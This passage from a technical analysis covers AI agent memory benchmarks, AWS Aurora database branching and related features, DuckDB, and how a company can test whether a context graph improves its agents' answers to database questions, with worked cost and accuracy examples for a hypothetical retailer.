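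*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests whether memory can help a web agent become as useful as an experienced colleague. The memory system receives records of past work one after another, then returns a limited amount of material for each question. The same model always writes the answer, so a better score should come from better memory. The benchmark queries the memory itself, so it doesn't test whether an agent would know when to do so.

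The closest test to specialized company work comes from construction. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, 2026) tested agents with questions about digital building models. The answers also depended on client decisions and engineering conventions mentioned only in conversation. Memory systems based on similarity search, graphs and files often retrieved material on the right topic but had stored the project facts incompletely or in fragments. At the retailer, a comparable record might say that a seal had failed without identifying the machine. If Harbor Hotels owned six machines, the agent couldn't tell which one was due for replacement.

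*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) concludes that agents with high benchmark scores frequently fail to adapt over long periods or reuse skills in open-ended settings. It attributes this to benchmarks that mostly require short-term retrieval in fixed environments. High scores may therefore not carry over to a company's own work.

Bhonsle and colleagues use replay tests at Salesforce to check whether memories are correct, current and safe. The retailer could replay Lina's sessions in order, change her address and the replacement policy partway through, and check where the agent sends the next part and which version of the policy it applies. The retailer could then start a session as a different customer and check that nothing about Lina appears.

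## Giving agents databases to work in: Aurora, Iceberg tables and DuckDB

An agent that writes or tests software needs a database it can change without affecting customers, and neither a context graph nor agent memory provides one. On 2 December, AWS previewed four Aurora features that together meet this need and also support hosting many small applications and analysing live records. *AWS adapts its Aurora database to the demands of AI agents* (Gillin, 2026) reports that all four work with existing Aurora databases.

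### How agents use a database differently from people

Suppose the retailer runs its online shop on a 1 TB Aurora PostgreSQL database. A developer changing how the shop records returns might write one version, wait for a turn on the staging database (a shared test copy) and try it the next morning. A coding agent can write five versions in an hour and must test each one on realistic data. Three such agents would need 15 test databases, most for less than a day.

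A shared staging database works poorly for this. If one agent renames a column while another runs its tests, the second agent's tests fail even though its code is correct, and it may spend an hour rewriting that code. Xata, which sells a rival product, says the results include overwritten test data and conflicting migrations (scripts that change a database's structure). Ganapathy Krishnamoorthy, AWS's vice president of database services, told Gillin that agents copy the code for each attempt and need a matching copy of the database that is "quick to create and is not expensive."

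Agents also run analytical queries on live records. The retailer's support agent might look up which coffee machine seals have failed most often in five years. That query reads millions of rows, and on the production database it would compete with customers' checkouts for resources.

Some tests don't need real data. AWS's *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL now supports creating and connecting to a database* (2026) announced in March that customers could create a serverless database in seconds. The new version of AWS Amplify, a service for web applications, gives each code branch a PostgreSQL database with no real customer data, as GeekRadar's *The new AWS Amplify gives every preview a database* (2026) explains. Such a database is enough to check whether a sign-in page works, but it won't reveal that 300 of the retailer's oldest customer records have no postcode, which could break a new delivery form.

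### Branching a production database

Database branching gives an agent a writable version of an Aurora PostgreSQL database in about a minute, with the production data already in it. It uses copy-on-write, which means that the branch shares the original's stored data and takes up new space only for changes. If an agent at the retailer tested a new address format, the process would look like this:

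1. The agent requests a branch through AWS's MCP server or Kiro, AWS's development environment. Aurora gives the branch its own serverless computing capacity and its own endpoint, the address to which programs connect.
2. The agent reads Lina's record. Aurora fetches it from the same storage page (a small block of data) that production uses.
3. The agent changes Lina's address. Aurora writes a new version of that page for the branch, and production keeps the old one, so the shop still sends her parts to Pier Street.
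4. The agent finishes its tests. Once the branch is idle, its computing capacity falls to zero.
5. The branch expires, and Aurora deletes it.

An Aurora cluster (one database system with its storage) can have up to 50 branches by default, and customers can have that limit raised. The table compares 50 branches of the retailer's database with 50 full copies, assuming that each agent changes 2 GB and that storage costs $0.10 per GB per month.

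| | 50 full copies | 50 branches |
|---|---|---|
| Extra storage at the start | 50 × 1 TB = 50 TB | Almost none |
| Extra storage after the changes | 50 TB | 50 × 2 GB = 100 GB |
| Extra storage cost per month | $5,000 | $10 |

The saving depends on what the agents do. Some migrations, such as changing a column's type, rewrite a whole table. A branch that runs one on a 300 GB table needs about 300 GB of its own storage, and 50 such branches need about 15 TB.

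Computing capacity may cost more than storage. If each branch uses $0.50 of capacity an hour, 50 branches that work for two hours a day cost $50 a day. If agents leave programs running that query the branches around the clock, the cost rises to $600 a day. A team should therefore confirm that its branches go idle.

李's *亚马逊云科技推出Aurora PostgreSQL 分支，重塑开发测试效率的新利器* (2026) reports that a branch in the preview lasts between one hour and 90 days. It runs on a single computing instance without automatic backups, failover to another data center or a service guarantee, and nobody can change its settings after creation. AiSeek's *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL Launches Database Branch Creation Feature (Preview)* (2026) adds that the database must run PostgreSQL 17 or later and be in Ohio, Frankfurt or Mumbai.

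李 also advises against using branches for performance benchmarks. An Aurora clone is better for them because the customer can choose its hardware, add read-only replicas and back it up separately. For major upgrades of the production database, AWS offers blue/green deployments, which keep a second environment up to date with production and then switch live traffic to it.

### Personal data on a branch

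Changes to a branch don't affect production data, but the branch can still expose that data because it starts with every customer's name, address and repair history. It also inherits the original database's encryption, user roles and dynamic data masking, which hides certain values from certain users when they run a query. Krishnamoorthy presented masking as the way to let agents work with production data safely.

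Masking covers only the columns someone has written a rule for. The retailer may mask `customers.phone` but forget the `notes` column in `repairs`, where an agent can read the number a technician typed after "call Lina on her mobile". The agent may also connect with a developer's role, which can see everything. 李 also warns that inherited controls don't anonymize data or remove permissions a role already has.

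Before giving agents access, the retailer could sign in to a branch with the agent's role, read a few rows from every table and look for anything that identifies a person. It should also check the test logs, because if a failed test prints Lina's record, the log may still contain it after Aurora has deleted the branch.

If strict masking replaces every phone number with the same row of asterisks, the agent can't tell whether two customers share a number, so it can't properly test a feature that merges duplicate accounts. Invented but realistic phone numbers would work better for that test than real or masked ones.

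### Forgotten branches

Automatic expiry stops branches from accumulating indefinitely, but agents can still reach the branch limit if the expiry period is too long. If the retailer's agents create ten branches a day and each lasts 90 days, they reach the default limit of 50 on the fifth day. With a four-hour expiry, they would have no more than ten at once.

Databricks, whose own database service has branches, suggests setting them to expire after two to four hours for automated tests, one to seven days for work on a feature and 30 days for long-term testing. It warns that branches without an expiry accumulate and raise storage costs. Copy-on-write storage keeps the old version of any page that production changes while a branch still uses it, so a branch can take up more space over time even if nobody changes it. Customers who plan to keep Aurora branches for months should ask how AWS bills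 for those old pages.

Old branches also complicate requests to delete personal data. Suppose an agent creates a branch on 20 May that expires after 90 days, and Lina asks the retailer to erase her data on 1 June. The retailer deletes her record from production, but it stays in the branch until 18 August unless someone deletes the branch sooner.

If a branch expires too early, evidence is lost. A reviewer who asks on Friday why a test failed on Wednesday may find that the branch no longer exists. 李 recommends attaching the migration version, test results and any diagnostic information to the proposed code change, so that the reviewer doesn't need the branch.

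### When a change passes on a branch and fails in production

A branch contains the data as it was when the agent created it. Suppose an agent creates a branch on Monday and tests a migration that stops two customers from having the same tax number. The branch has no duplicates, so the migration succeeds. On Wednesday a salesperson enters an existing customer a second time by mistake, and on Thursday PostgreSQL rejects the new rule when the team runs the migration on production. A final test on a fresh branch just before release would have caught the duplicate.

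Testing on a fresh branch wouldn't reveal problems that appear only under production traffic. For example, changing a column's type can lock a table while PostgreSQL rewrites it. A four-minute lock would affect no one else on the branch, where the agent is the only user, but it would hold up 200 orders in production, where 50 customers check out each minute. The team could check the test results for long locks, or choose a migration that makes the change in small steps.

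Two agents' changes can also fail when combined, even if each passes its own tests. If one agent removes the column `return_reason` while the other adds a report that reads it, each change works on its own branch. The team has to test the changes together before release.

AiSeek notes that writes to an Aurora branch never flow back to the source database, so the branch can't be merged like a code branch. To release the address change, the retailer would run the agent's migration script on production. Anything the agent fixed by hand on the branch but left out of the script, such as those 300 missing postcodes, would still be wrong in production. A simple precaution is to create a second branch and run only the script on it.

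### Neon and other earlier branching products

AWS added database branching after several rivals. Neon, Databricks' PostgreSQL service, already offered branches that start with the original database's data and stop using computing capacity when idle. Appwrite's *Branches* describes a branch as a short-lived copy of a PostgreSQL database with its own endpoint. Like AWS, Appwrite can't merge a branch back into the original database. Supabase, another PostgreSQL service, normally starts its preview branches with sample data.

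Aurora already had clones, which also use copy-on-write. Neon points out that only the first 15 clones of a database share its storage and the sixteenth is a full copy. For the retailer, that copy would add 1 TB.

| Product | Data at the start | How the copy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora branch | Production data | Aurora deletes it after 1 hour to 90 days |
| Aurora clone | Production data | The customer deletes it |
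| Neon branch | The original's data | Neon deletes it at a set time, if the user has chosen one |
| Supabase preview branch | Sample data | Supabase deletes it when developers merge or close the code change |

The details about Aurora clones and Supabase come from Neon, which competes with both.

Krishnamoorthy told Gillin that AWS's version differs in its automated lifecycle management and in the Aurora system underneath. The first claim is weak, because Neon's console also sets new branches to delete automatically after one day by default. Automated lifecycle management does distinguish AWS's version from Aurora's own clones, which have no expiry date.

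The second claim is stronger for companies that already use Aurora. Each branch is a full Aurora serverless instance that inherits the production database's security policies and receives its patches automatically. A retailer that moved its test data to another vendor would have to recreate its roles and masking rules there and keep both sets up to date. This advantage is much smaller for a company that has no database yet.

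In Databricks' service Lakebase, the database's files sit in ordinary cloud storage in an open format, so other programs can analyze them directly. *Lakebase* (Dange, Dragus and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Aurora, which separates storage from computing but keeps its data in a proprietary format that only one engine can read. The researchers work for Databricks, but the difference matters to a company whose agents need to analyze the same records that its application changes. Aurora handles this by copying those records into Iceberg tables.

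### Many small applications in one cluster

If agents make software cheap to build, companies will have more of it. The retailer's staff might ask agents for 300 small applications in a year, such as a gift card tracker or a rota for the repair team. Most will have a handful of users. If each application had its own Aurora cluster, the retailer would have 300 clusters to pay for, patch and back up.

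Data groups let a company put more than 1,000 tenants or databases in one Aurora PostgreSQL cluster. Each group has its own encryption key, and the company can restore or move one group without affecting the others. If an agent deletes half the gift card records on Tuesday, the retailer can restore that group to Monday's state without changing the repair rota, which is in another group. In an ordinary shared cluster, restoring the whole system to Monday's state would also erase everyone else's changes since then.

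The feature also addresses the noisy-neighbor problem, in which one tenant uses so much capacity that the others slow down. If the gift card tracker becomes popular before Christmas, the retailer can move it to a dedicated cluster, which AWS says takes seconds. The other 299 applications still share one cluster, so a fault there could affect them all. The retailer should keep anything it can't do without for an hour, such as the checkout, outside that cluster.

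Database cluster groups suit companies that already have many clusters. A company can manage hundreds of them as one, coordinate their upgrades, backups and recovery, and still control each separately. A routing layer sends each query to the cluster that holds the relevant data. If the retailer kept British customers in one cluster and German customers in another, an agent could look up Harbor Hotels without knowing which cluster holds its record. A question about customers in both countries needs data from both clusters, so the retailer should test whether one query can combine them.

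Cluster groups work only with Aurora MySQL for now, though PostgreSQL support is planned. Branching, data groups and the S3 Tables integration are for Aurora PostgreSQL, so no single database can use all four previews yet.

### Copying live records into Iceberg tables

The fourth feature continuously replicates data from Aurora PostgreSQL into Iceberg tables in S3 Tables. The support agent could then analyze five years of seal failures in the Iceberg copy without slowing the shop's checkout.

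Companies could already do this, with more work. In June 2026 AWS published a design with six components. PostgreSQL records every change in a log, and a program called Debezium reads the new entries. Other components carry the changes to S3 Tables, which combines small files into larger ones. The team that builds this has to run and monitor each part. If Debezium stops at midnight, the agents will still be using yesterday's orders in the morning, perhaps without any warning.

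AWS also has simpler routes. AWS's *Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL zero-ETL integration with Amazon SageMaker is now available* (2025) introduced a near-real-time replica that Iceberg-compatible tools can read. ETL, short for "extract, transform, load", is the process of copying data into an analytical system. For Aurora MySQL, AWS has described using a Glue job to write tables to S3 Tables.

AWS's *Replicate changes from databases to Apache Iceberg tables using Amazon Data Firehose* announced an earlier preview of a similar feature for PostgreSQL and MySQL, but AWS ended that preview on 30 September 2025, and customers can no longer use it. A company that tries the new integration should therefore keep its existing pipeline until AWS makes the feature generally available.

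Changes in Aurora take time to reach the Iceberg table, and that delay determines what agents can safely do with the copy. It hardly matters for a five-year analysis. But suppose the retailer has one coffee machine left and the copy runs five minutes behind. A customer buys the machine at 10:00, and at 10:02 an agent checks the copy and promises the same machine to Lina. For stock, payments and account balances, agents should query Aurora itself. The retailer can measure the delay by adding a test row to Aurora every minute for a day, including the busiest hour, when replication has the most changes to process, and recording when each row appears in the Iceberg table.

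Making new data available sooner can slow down analysis. AWS says that high volumes of incoming data in its Kinesis streaming service create many small files, which forces a choice between fresh data and efficient queries. Writing one file every ten seconds produces 8,640 files a day for each table, compared with 144 when writing every ten minutes. Combining files in the background reduces the problem but takes time and computing capacity.

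The copy also needs its own access rules. The retailer should check whether a phone number that Aurora masks for the support agent is still masked in the Iceberg table.

### DuckDB for quick analysis

Agents can also query stored history from within Aurora. Gillin (2026) reported in *AWS embeds DuckDB in its PostgreSQL DBMS to speed queries* that AWS added this feature on 30 September. With DuckDB built into Aurora PostgreSQL, one query can combine live rows with Iceberg or Parquet files (Parquet is a common format for analytical data). AWS says the system filters data at the source where it can. For example, if the support agent compares today's leaks with last May's, Aurora can skip the records from other months.

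DuckDB is useful to agents because it is small. AWS explains that it runs inside another program and needs no separate server. An agent that works in Python can load a sample of the retailer's orders and query it immediately. Suppose the agent needs 40 short queries to understand an unfamiliar table. It would wait 80 seconds if a large shared query service took two seconds to start each one, but only four seconds if DuckDB took a tenth of a second. The agent can then send one well-chosen query to the larger service.

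AWS bought DuckLabs, the company behind DuckDB, in a deal announced in August. Channel Insider's *AWS Buys DuckLabs, the Company Behind Open-Source Database DuckDB* (2026) reported that DuckLabs had more than 30 employees and that neither side had disclosed the price. The founders, Raasveldt and Mühleisen, wrote in *DuckLabs to Join AWS, Projects to Remain Open Source* (2026) that DuckDB would stay free under the permissive MIT license, with a nonprofit foundation in charge.

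The re:Invent announcement on 1 December had three parts, according to DuckDB (2026):

- Amazon Athena can run queries on DuckDB. This service is in preview, with general release planned for 2027.
- DuckDB Scales spreads work across several machines for jobs of more than 100 TB. It is available first in Athena, and an open-source version should follow in the first half of 2027.
- Extensions that connect DuckDB to Athena and Redshift are available now.

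LeMagIT expects the DuckDB engine to reach all of AWS's data services during 2027 (*AWS dope ses services à DuckDB pour accélérer les requêtes IA*, 2026).

AWS says in a press release that Athena with DuckDB is up to twice as fast as version 3 of Athena's own engine, and up to 50% cheaper for queries on 100 GB or more (PR Newswire's *亚马逊云科技全面选择DuckDB，赋能Agentic时代的数据分析*). Both are best-case figures relative to AWS's own earlier engine, and the cost figure doesn't cover the small exploratory queries that agents run most. A company can rerun a week of its agents' queries on both engines and compare the bills.

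Most companies may never need DuckDB Scales. Andy Warfield of AWS and DuckDB co-creator Hannes Mühleisen argue that many analytics jobs fit on one machine (Faye, 2026, *DuckDB and AWS make the case for single-node analytics*). The retailer's 1 TB database is a good example because a query about seals reads only a few of its columns.

### How far this answers the criticism about live data

AWS Context's support for Aurora and DynamoDB partly answered Jake Dolezal's complaint in June that AWS neglected live operational data. AWS has since gone further for Aurora with DuckDB, which lets an agent combine live rows with history in one query, and the S3 Tables integration, which gives analytical tools a recent copy of the data.

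Branching doesn't address Dolezal's point, although AWS announced it as part of the same effort. A branch is out of date as soon as the production database changes. A stale copy is fine for testing code, but an agent that used Monday's branch to answer a customer on Wednesday would miss two days of orders.

The Albertson account of the keynote presents the new features as a way to streamline agents' access to operational data, but they mainly cover Aurora PostgreSQL, and much of a company's live data is elsewhere. If Lina asks when her new coffee machine will arrive, the agent can see in Aurora that the machine left the warehouse at 9:15, but it needs a separate connection to the courier's system to get the van's current position.

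## Testing whether context makes answers more accurate

Amazon and two early users of AWS Context have published figures on how much a context graph helps, all favorable. Lagonsin reports results from BBVA, 3M and one of Amazon's internal tests. Shimmin repeats two more figures, which Amazon gave for Quick and Futurum had not verified. Futurum discloses that it has worked for companies named in the analysis.

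| Who measured | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBVA | Loan processing, including the risk of default | 54% of answers right with raw data, 89% in early testing with AWS Context, up to 97% after corrections |
| 3M | "Top questions" about sales orders | Accuracy doubled |
| Amazon | Finding the right dashboard | Agents succeeded 40% more often |
| Amazon, with Quick | Retrieving information for internal teams | Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points |
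| Amazon, with Quick | The same | Tenfold improvement in token efficiency |

The published accounts leave out how many questions each test had, who graded the answers and which model the agents used. BBVA's account also doesn't say whether the bank got 97% by asking the same questions its staff had corrected.

### What the figures could mean

BBVA's result is the most informative because it includes a baseline. Gregorio Blanco said the bank's agents previously "only had raw data," so the 35-point gain is relative to agents with no business rules. Typing the specialists' rules into a prompt might have produced part of that gain without a graph. Part of it could also come from a better model, if BBVA changed models between the two tests.

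If the accuracy of 3M's agents doubled, it started at 50% or less. It might have risen from 45% to 90%, which would be good enough for many reports, or from 20% to 40%, which would leave most answers wrong. The "top questions" are probably the ones staff ask most often. Stewards have good reason to define the terms in those questions first, so accuracy on rarer questions may have improved less.

Amazon's 40% improvement in finding dashboards could mean that agents found the right one for 70 of 100 requests instead of 50, or for 14 instead of 10. Either way, the figure doesn't measure whether agents answer correctly, since an agent can open the right revenue dashboard and still read the wrong quarter. The 29-point gain in retrieval doesn't measure this either. It probably comes from a different test, because a 29-point gain would be a 40% improvement only if accuracy rose from 72.5% to 101.5%,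 which is impossible.

The tenfold token figure might mean that an agent reads 5,000 tokens per question instead of 50,000. That is plausible if the agent it was compared with had to load the description of every table. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of methods for turning questions into database queries, explains that a semantic layer (a shared set of business definitions for data) reduces cost and delay by narrowing the model's search to selected entities and precomputed totals. The reduction in tokens would be much smaller if the comparison agent had one page of written instructions and a dozen tables.

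### How many questions a test needs

Suppose BBVA asked 100 questions and the agent answered 89 correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind might have given 85 or 92. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the agent's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be from the score. If the agent gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the Wilson method calculates the interval as follows, with *z* = 1.96:

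(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Questions | Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 89 | 89% | 81% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 89% | 87% to 91% |

With 100 questions, the interval around the original 54% would run from 44% to 63%, so chance alone would probably not explain the rise to 89%. The interval around 89% would run from 81% to 94%, which means anywhere from almost one wrong answer in five to about one in 17. Both intervals assume that the questions are a fair sample, so they don't correct for a test that left out the hard ones.

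The 97% also might not hold for new questions. Suppose specialists corrected eight of the 11 wrong answers and the agent stored the corrections. If BBVA then asked the same 100 questions again, the agent would get 97 right even if it had learned nothing that applied to other loans. On 100 new questions, it might still get only 89 right unless the corrections contained general rules.

EconoTimes' *AWS Assembles Pieces of Enterprise AI Stack Around Context, Controls and Compute* (2026) lists agent feedback among the AWS Context extensions still in preview, so a company that wants the kind of learning Blanco described should check which release includes it. EconoTimes adds that customers still have to show that this learning improves the economics of a specific workflow.

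### When a task needs ten right answers

BBVA's figures are for answers, but a decision about a loan may depend on several of them, such as the applicant's income, existing debts and missed payments. If a task needs ten right answers and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is the accuracy of one answer multiplied by itself ten times:

| Accuracy of each answer | Chance that all ten are right |
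|---|---|
| 89% | 31% |
| 97% | 74% |
| 99% | 90% |

An improvement from 89% to 97% would therefore more than double the number of tasks the agent completes without a mistake. Even at 97%, about one task in four would contain an error.

Real errors often occur together, so the same number of errors affects fewer applications. For example, an agent that misunderstands the term "missed payment" may get three answers wrong for one applicant and none wrong for the next. In the most extreme case, all the errors would fall in 3% of the applications and the other 97% would be entirely right. It also helps if the agent checks its work partway through, for example by comparing its total for an applicant's debts with a credit report.

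### Experiments on company databases

Researchers have tested the same idea with published questions and methods. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob asked GPT-4 questions about an insurance database without giving it worked examples. The model answered 16.7% of the questions correctly when it wrote SQL and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. On the easiest questions about the simplest part of the database, the rates rose to about 25% and 71%.

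GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also changed two things at once, giving the model more information about the data and having it write queries in SPARQL, a language for graphs, instead of SQL. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) concludes that the richness of the descriptions matters, not the query language. It cites a comparison in which models given only terse descriptions did worse with SPARQL (17.2%) than with SQL (29.7%). A company may therefore get much of the benefit by describing its tables well, without converting its data to a graph.

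Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, kept the query language the same and changed only the information. They gave three models 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Each model answered once with only the database's schema, and once with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters in which an analyst explained the measures, conventions and ambiguous terms. The models had one attempt at each question and couldn't look at the data first. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query needed too much memory, which left 99:

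| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Questions right only with the document | Questions right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

If the document had no effect, a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in 600 tests. In this experiment, context improved accuracy but did not save tokens. The document increased input tokens by a small amount, between 14% and 22%.

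Many of the errors, like the retailer's $92 million answer, came from valid queries that produced no warning. The models added up daily stock counts across all dates, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They chose the wrong table when a question said only "sales." They also interpreted "last quarter" relative to the present, although the data ended in 2009. With the document, about 30% of answers were still wrong, mostly on questions that needed very complex queries or calculations the document didn't define, such as percentiles.

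Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic layers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, but any bias toward its own answers would probably affect both conditions and change the gain little. The analyst who wrote the document knew the data but hadn't seen the final questions. Someone who knew less about the planned test might have written a less useful document.

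They also briefly mention an internal experiment in which an agent that had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools did no better than a model given only the schema. A model always sees a document in its prompt, but an agent has to realize that a rule might exist before it searches for one. AWS Context also relies on search, so a buyer's test should include questions that don't hint at a special rule, such as "What were sales last quarter?"

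A graph can help by explaining the tables or by reducing how many a model has to consider. Rumiantsau and Fokeev summarize a 2024 study at Bayer in which GPT-4 answered 60 questions about drug safety. It got 8.3% right with the full schema, 78.3% right with a document about the business, and 50% right with a narrower schema and no document. Rumiantsau and Fokeev credit the document with the improvement, but by these figures narrowing the schema accounts for 42 of the 70 percentage points. AWS Context could therefore help a model find the right tables even before stewards have defined many terms.

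Some vendors' tests are much smaller. In 2025 Databricks reported that its system answered 53% of 15 test questions correctly at first, 80% with better descriptions, and 100% with full definitions and example queries. Each question was worth almost seven percentage points, and by the Wilson method, a perfect score on so few questions is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 80%.

### Whether stronger models need less context

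dbt Labs, another company that sells a semantic layer, repeated the insurance test in 2026 with newer models. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90.0% right when it wrote SQL and 98.2% when it used the semantic layer. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 84.1% to 100%. Better models are only part of the reason for the high starting rates, because in both conditions the models worked with data that dbt Labs had already organized for analysis.

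| Test | Gain in accuracy | Share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 37.5 points | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 8.2 points | 82% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | 15.9 points | 100% |

The semantic layer raised accuracy by fewer percentage points for the newer models because they made fewer mistakes without it, but it removed a larger share of those mistakes. Over ten independent steps, Sonnet's chance of making no mistake would rise from 35% to 83%, so an eight-point gain in accuracy on each step can still be worth paying for.

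The models also failed differently with the semantic layer, usually declining to answer, whereas their failures with SQL were confident wrong numbers. Like Stardog's product, dbt's software writes the SQL itself, so a request for a measure that doesn't exist produces an error. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes an agent with a similar design. Agents that write their own SQL after consulting AWS Context may not have this protection.

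Context also helps human experts. BIRD, a set of database questions from 2023, comes with short notes that explain the data. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, these notes raised GPT-4's score from 34.9% to 54.9% and human experts' scores from 72.4% to 93.0%. A much weaker model gained only five points, perhaps because it couldn't make use of the notes.

However, stronger agents can work out more themselves. An agent that can inspect the stock table may notice that the table has a new row for every product each day, and so avoid adding the days together. It may also notice that the data ends in 2009. Software can also collect some of this knowledge in advance. AskData, a 2025 system, reached 82% on BIRD by automatically examining the data and past queries and generating its own descriptions.

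But the data doesn't show choices that people made, such as using "sales" to mean online sales unless someone specifies otherwise. As models improve, a context layer will probably help less with facts that an agent can find in the data but remain useful for choices like these. A company can estimate the remaining benefit by sorting 50 of its agents' recent errors into those involving facts in the data and those involving people's choices.

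### A test for buyers

The retailer could find out whether AWS Context improves its own agents' answers in six steps:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from those that staff sent to analysts last year. Keep the vague ones, and add a few that the data can't answer.
2. Ask two people who know the data to work out the right answers separately and settle any differences before an agent sees the questions. Keep a fixed copy of the data so that the answers don't change.
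3. Divide the questions at random into 100 for practice and 100 for the final test. Stewards can use the practice questions to write definitions and correct the graph, but they don't see the others.
4. Run the same model on the final questions with no added context, with written prompts and with the graph. Let it inspect the data and retry failed queries each time, as it would in normal use.
5. Sort the responses into right answers, confident wrong answers and refusals, without telling the graders which version produced them. Count requests for clarification with refusals, unless the question was too vague to answer.
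6. Record the tokens and time for each question, and the hours that staff spent on the prompts and the graph.

The second step is important because answer keys contain errors too. Audits cited by Rumiantsau and Fokeev found that 7–10% of BIRD's notes were wrong or missing. If a model grades the answers, it should come from a different company than the model under test, and a person should check a sample of its decisions.

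Holding back half the questions prevents stewards from fitting the definitions to the test. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent* identifies such overfitting as a problem in maintaining a semantic layer. For example, a steward who sees the question "What did Harbor Hotels spend in May?" might add a rule for that customer alone, which would raise the score without helping anyone who asks about another hotel.

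The version with written prompts shows whether the retailer needs a graph. The comparison is fair only if the people who write the prompts have as much time as the stewards who work on the graph. Otherwise, the graph might do better only because people put more work into it.

The results on the 100 final questions might look like this (all figures are invented):

| | No added context | Written prompts | Graph |
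|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 | 78 | 84 |
| Confident wrong answers | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Refusals | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Tokens per question | 30,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 |
| Seconds per question | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The graph gives 29 more right answers than no context, but written prompts alone give 23 more. A vendor that published only the first and last columns could truthfully report a rise from 55% to 84%, but a company that already has good prompts would gain six points from adding the graph.

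That six-point difference could be luck. Suppose 11 questions were answered correctly only with the graph and five only with the prompts. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 20% of the time. With 300 questions and the same pattern, the split would be 33 to 15, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

The evidence for a difference in confident wrong answers is stronger. If 11 questions had a confident wrong answer only with the prompts and two had one only with the graph, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Fewer confident wrong answers could matter more to the retailer than the extra right answers. If a wrong figure costs $200 to correct and a refusal costs $10 of an analyst's time, the failures on these 100 questions would cost $3,070 with the prompts and $1,300 with the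 graph.

The retailer should also count refusals, because an agent that declined every question would never give a wrong answer. It should test the agent on complete tasks too, such as preparing a quarterly board report, since scores on single questions don't show whether errors are spread across many reports or concentrated in a few.

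## Choosing a context layer: cost, portability and competing products

Once a company has measured how much a graph helps its agents, it can compare that benefit with the cost. AWS charges nothing to create and store a context graph for the database and analytics services on Lagonsin's list. The PR Newswire release also limits the offer to supported AWS data services. Lagonsin gives no price for agents' queries, document processing or sources outside AWS, so a company should get those prices from AWS before it builds agents that depend on the graph.

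### What the free offer leaves open

The retailer's `customers` table in Aurora and `orders` table in DynamoDB clearly qualify. Its contracts may not, because they are PDF files in S3, and the list includes databases and analytics services but not ordinary file storage. Its European orders are in Snowflake, which AWS Context can reach only through a preview feature. AWS could start charging for that connection when the preview ends.

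The price of queries matters most, because that cost would grow with use. Suppose the retailer's agents answer 2,000 questions a day and call the graph three times for each one. That makes 180,000 calls in a 30-day month. These prices are invented:

| Price per call | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| $0.001 | $180 |
| $0.01 | $1,800 |
| $0.10 | $18,000 |

A steward who spends 80 hours a month on the graph at $60 an hour costs $4,800. Queries would cost more than the steward only if AWS charged over 2.7 cents per call. Below that price, the retailer would save more by making the steward's work quicker than by reducing calls.

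The retailer also pays for the model's tokens and for the queries agents run in Redshift or Athena, whether or not it uses a graph. A one-week trial with a few agents would show how these costs change together.

### What S3 annotations cost

AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page lists annotations at the same price as S3 Standard, the ordinary storage class, even when the file itself is in a cheaper archive. AWS also charges for each annotation that a program writes, reads or copies.

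Suppose the retailer attaches one 10 KB annotation to each of a million files in AWS's US East region. Storage there costs $0.023 per GB a month, and write requests cost $0.005 per 1,000. The last two rows apply only if the retailer turns on S3 Metadata to make the annotations searchable.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1,000,000 × 10 KB = 9.54 GB; 9.54 × $0.023 | $0.22 a month |
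| Writing | 1,000,000 × $0.005 ÷ 1,000 | $5.00 once |
| Logging the changes | 1,000,000 × $0.30 ÷ 1,000,000 | $0.30 once |
| Processing for the annotation table | 9.54 GB × $0.002 | $0.02 once |

The annotation table would add about 25 cents a month if it took up the same space as the annotations.

The rule about colder storage makes a larger percentage difference. If the million files are 1 MB each and sit in Glacier Deep Archive, the cheapest class, storing them costs about $1.17 a month. The annotations contain only 1% as much data but add almost a fifth to that bill. At the archive's own rate, they would cost about one cent a month.

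Frequent changes cost more than storage. Rewriting every annotation daily would cost $150 a month. Splitting each 10 KB annotation into ten would raise the initial cost of writing them from $5 to $50, so it is cheaper to keep facts that change together in one annotation. Copying the million files to a new location would cost another $5, because S3 writes each annotation again.

Producing the text could cost far more than any of this. Ten kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens, so a model would have to write 2.5 billion tokens, which would cost $2,500 at an assumed $1 per million. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Amazon S3 Annotations* (2026) quotes Corey Quinn, chief cloud economist at The Duckbill Group, who joked that "your AI will generate the data, then pay Athena to read it back." The retailer could avoid most of the expense by annotating only the files its agents use.

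### What a departing customer could take

AWS promises to publish "key elements" of the context layer in Iceberg format, while *AWS enters the context layer race* reports that all the metadata is available this way, with no proprietary interfaces. AWS's wording is the safer basis for a decision because it allows for the possibility that some elements may stay inside the service.

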